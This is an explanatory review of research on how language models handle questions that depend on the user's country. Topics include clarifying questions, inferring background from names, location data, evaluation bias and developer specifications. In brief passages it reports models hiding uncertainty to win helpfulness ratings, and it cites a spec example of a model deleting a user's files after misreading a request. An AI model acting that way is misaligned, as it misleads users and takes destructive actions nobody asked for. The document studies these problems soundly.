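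Most models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but when asked to answer, they typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. Anthropic's models asked for clarification most often, but only on about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding passages from Wikipedia made answers more accurate and clarifying questions even rarer.

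The models also labeled many clear questions ambiguous, so a model that asked for clarification whenever it labeled a question ambiguous would often ask unnecessarily. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1, and a task that calls for a direct answer may itself discourage questions.

Newer research agents, which search the web in many steps and write a long report, have the same problem. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined how three junior researchers reworded their questions after seeing an agent's first answer. In 176 cases, the new version included information missing from the original. Of these, 45% added a limit on scope, such as a time, place or population.

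The researchers then removed such details from existing test questions and gave both versions to three agents, including one that ran on GPT-5.4. For most agents and sets of questions, removing the details made the reports significantly worse at meeting the original need. The citations remained about as accurate, so a user could get a well-sourced report on the wrong country.

All three agents most often continued with no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. Asking is more useful with these agents than in a short chat, because a user who gets the wrong report has to read it, work out what went wrong and wait for another.

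### Training models to ask better questions

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model to ask about missing details in requests for images. They started with detailed descriptions, hid some of the details and wrote a short request from the rest. A second model played the user, which had the full description but revealed only what the small model asked about. The small model's reward was the share of the hidden details that it recovered. Some simulated users ran out of patience, which encouraged the small model to ask its most useful questions first.

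In a preregistered experiment, 76 people used the assistants to recreate reference images in 456 sessions. With training, the assistant helped people match the images significantly better, with fewer questions and in less time. A clarifying question about something that matters can therefore save effort overall.

The experiment is less informative about how people would react to "Which country are you in?" The participants had agreed to a task that involved describing an image, whereas someone who asks how to greet a neighbour may not expect any questions in return. But this question is easier to answer than most, because almost anyone can name their country in a word or two.

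### Guessing from a name

Guessing from cues avoids interrupting the user with a question. A model can do this before answering, by rewriting the question to include the missing detail. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) reports that detecting and rewriting underspecified questions improves answers. But if nothing in the conversation points to a country, the model can only guess which one to add.

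A user's name is one of the cues that a service is most likely to have. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI found the user's name to be the most common single item in ChatGPT's stored memories. Pawar and colleagues tested how strongly a name affects a model's suggestions. They used 900 popular first names, 30 from each of 30 countries, half of them men's and half women's.

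Four open models received an instruction that began with "My name is" and one of these names, followed by questions about food, clothing, traditions or rituals. Another model judged whether each reply favoured a particular country's culture, and its verdicts matched human labels on 95% of a sample. The researchers then calculated

name effect = share of replies favouring the name's country − the same share with no name given

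The subtraction is necessary because the models favoured some countries even without a name, most often Japan and India.

Korean and Russian names had some of the strongest effects, at about 0.4 to 0.5 in Llama 3.1. Indian names also had a strong effect in every model. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had weak effects, which were negative in some models. With an Irish name, those models made Irish suggestions less often than with no name. A smaller test of GPT-4o mini gave similar results.

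Many names also belong to more than one country. The table gives the researchers' scores for four of them.

| Name | Countries that the models' suggestions favoured |
|---|---|
| James | United States 12.2%, United Kingdom 5.5%, Ireland 3.4%, Canada 0.6% |
| Juan | Mexico 13.9%, United States 11.3%, Spain 6.2%, Peru 3.0% |
| Mohammed | Morocco 6.9%, Egypt 5.0% |
| Jun | Japan 19.5%, China 10.1%, Philippines 2.8% |

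This overlap may partly explain the weak effect of Irish names. James is common in several English-speaking countries, so it is poor evidence that someone is Irish, and the United States is the likelier guess even before the name is considered. A Canadian called James will have to mention Canada to get Canadian suggestions, while a user with a distinctively Korean name may get Korean ones without asking.

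Using the word "tradition" in the question had little effect by itself, but it led to many more culture-specific replies when the conversation also included a name. The study used small models and English questions, and it put the name at the start of the conversation, where the name may have had more influence than a signature at the bottom of an email. The study also had no real users, so it can't show how often the models' guesses would have been right.

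### When a correct guess is unwelcome

A model can be right about someone's background and still give the wrong answer. A woman with a Korean name who grew up in Denmark may follow only Danish customs. A recent migrant who asks what to bring to a dinner may be asking because the hosts' customs differ from the migrant's own. In both cases, the user's name is good evidence of family origin but not of which custom the user needs.

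People of mixed background may follow different customs with different relatives. A model that correctly infers that someone has an Iranian father may answer with Iranian customs when the question is about a dinner hosted by their Irish mother's family. Names can also give no sign of a person's background, since some immigrants adopt a name that is common in their new country.

Even when a model guesses a user's customs correctly, the user may not want an answer based on them. Someone who asks for dinner ideas may be tired of the dishes they grew up with. They may also dislike finding out that a service used a name they gave for another reason to sort them by ethnicity. A rule for when to ask should account for both problems, but a test that only checks whether the guess was right would miss them.

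Pawar and colleagues recommend that models tell users what they have assumed. A user who reads "Since you may be cooking Korean food" can object, but one who sees only a list of Korean dishes may not realise that their name affected the reply.

### Using account or location data

A service may already have a better cue than a name, such as the country in the user's account or an approximate location from the internet connection. Its software can add this to the model's instructions, which turns an implicit prompt into an explicit one. Naming the country generally works well for facts such as measurement units. But researchers who test this put the right country in the prompt themselves, so they don't measure how often a service's own data is wrong. An account may still list a country the user has left, and a VPN can make a user in Lyon appear to be in Amsterdam.

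Location data may also be accurate but give the wrong place for the question. The emergency number depends on where the caller is, a tax deadline depends on where the person owes tax, and the right dinner gift depends on who the hosts are. If a British resident is on holiday in Japan, the phone's location is enough to choose an emergency number but misleading about taxes.

When a model asks a user about tax, "Where do you owe tax?" is a better question than "Which country are you in?" because the answer depends on where the user owes tax, which may not be where they are. For customs that vary within a country, the model might need to know the user's region or community, which users may be less willing to share than their country.

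### Listing several customs

A model can list customs without knowing anything about the user, but it needs to label each one with where it applies. Someone in Madrid who reads "Call 112 or 911" can't tell which number to use. Grouping countries by answer keeps the list short. For example, 112 works throughout the European Union, and 911 works in the United States, Canada and Mexico.

Lists work less well when there are many answers. A model can list three labelled dinner gifts in one sentence, but listing a separate custom for each of India's states would take a page. The model also has to choose which places to include, and models tend to add the American answer in any language.

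Asking a model to be brief can make it drop the list. In Wang and Suresh's audit, 46% of the English replies covered several countries when there was no added instruction, but only 28% did when the model was told to answer "directly and concisely". General replies rose from 25% to 45%, while the share based on American rules barely changed. The instruction therefore mostly replaced comparisons with general answers, which are no more useful to someone who needs a rule to follow.

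### Answering for one place and naming it

If a model has to answer before the user's country is known, Wang and Suresh advise naming the assumed country at the start of the reply. For example, "In Spain, call 112" is two words longer than "Call 112". The model can then add a question, such as "Do you live somewhere else?", which users can ignore if the assumption was right.

Ceron and colleagues accepted clearly labelled American answers, but a Canadian who misses the label would still get the wrong rule. A recent migrant may not know which country's rule applies to them.

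Wen and colleagues found that, in three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that had not noticed the gap. This doesn't show that stating the assumption made the reports worse, because agents may be more likely to notice large gaps, which are harder to fill correctly. The score measured how well a report met the original need, so it could not capture the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that a reader can reject the report early.

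A better test would give people the same wrong-country answer with and without a label and count how many notice the error. The earlier comparison between asking and naming the country lacks this number.

### Judging replies without knowing the user

Developers often compare models by asking people or other models which of two replies to a question is better. If the question names no place, the evaluator has to imagine who asked it. An American evaluator might then see nothing wrong with an answer that assumes American conventions.

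Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, examined 3,580 questions from five collections that researchers use for such comparisons. About 18% lacked information essential for an answer, and 76% were open-ended. The researchers had language models write follow-up questions and possible answers to supply context. For "Is coffee good for you?", one follow-up was whether the user has hypertension. Human annotators judged about 76% of the follow-up questions important for clarifying the original.

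The researchers then compared pairs of models with and without this context. The table shows how often evaluators preferred GPT-4o, then how often they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Who received the context | Human evaluators | Automated evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Evaluators only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Models and evaluators | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

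Adding context changed which model won more often, but with human evaluators this happened only when the models received the context too. The human preferences suggest that GPT-4o was better at adapting to a user it knew something about, not at guessing what an unknown user needed. The human results are based on fewer than 100 comparisons per row, so Gemini's initial lead of 40 wins to 33 could easily be chance. The automated evaluators judged far more questions, so their reversal is more certain.

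Malaviya and colleagues also tested which users the default replies suited best. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate GPT-4o's replies for users with different backgrounds, and the ratings were higher for Western cultural contexts, middle-to-high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. On 25 questions for each category, human ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, so the culture result is tentative and the income result even more so.

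These evaluations can affect training as well as rankings. Su and Cardie argue that models learn to leave their uncertainty unstated because training rewards replies that people rate as helpful. A rater who doesn't know where the user lives may prefer a confident answer over a reply that asks for the user's location, even if the answer is for the wrong country.

### What developers have published

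OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a guideline from the February 2025 version: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) applies a similar idea to actions. A model that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" might delete all the user's files, so the spec advises models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions. This fits the rule for when to ask, since deleting someone's files is a serious mistake.

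OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August version with a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. A larger revision on October 29 added guidance on context, memory and personalisation and changed some default behaviours, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements. That guidance could affect how models use a stored name or home country, although the announcement does not mention location.

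Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which sets out how the company wants its models to think and behave. Such documents describe what developers intend, but models may not behave that way. Ceron and colleagues found American defaults in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but those defaults predate OpenAI's October revision, so they don't show whether its new guidance has helped.

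### Regional models and local sources

A model built for one region could be more likely to choose a suitable default without asking the user, but test results are mixed. AMALIA wrote in European Portuguese without being asked to. Most of the foods and public figures that India's Sarvam-M first suggested, however, were not Indian. Chinese models that had to give a single answer in English used American rules even more often than American models did.

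These tests measured different things, so their results don't contradict one another. They suggest that neither a developer's location nor training on a regional language guarantees local answers on every subject. A regional model can also be wrong for people elsewhere who use the same language. For example, AMALIA's default suits a reader in Lisbon better than one in São Paulo.

Web search has not reliably reduced the American default either. Across the three models that Ceron and colleagues tested with and without search, the share of replies that wrongly assumed the United States rose from 9.1% to 13.1% when search was on. Only Gemini improved significantly. Claude's share increased, but the researchers tested only for improvements, so they didn't establish whether that increase could be due to chance.

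Using a wider range of websites does not necessarily prevent a model from assuming the United States, because many different sites can come from the same country. For factual questions, Claude used 5,844 different sites and GPT-5.4 used 802, but Claude assumed the United States more than twice as often as GPT-5.4.

Part of the difficulty may be that the model writes its own search terms. When Wen and colleagues removed the scope from a question, the agents' searches contained more words that came from neither the user nor any page they had found. A model that assumes the United States could therefore add an American term to its search and find American pages that seem to confirm the assumption.

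Searching only local sources would avoid this, but only if the service already knows the place, because it has to choose between Spanish and Mexican sites before it searches. Ceron and colleagues tested general web search, so their results don't show how well a search limited to local sources would work. Such a search would probably help most with customs that a model gets wrong even when the question names the country.
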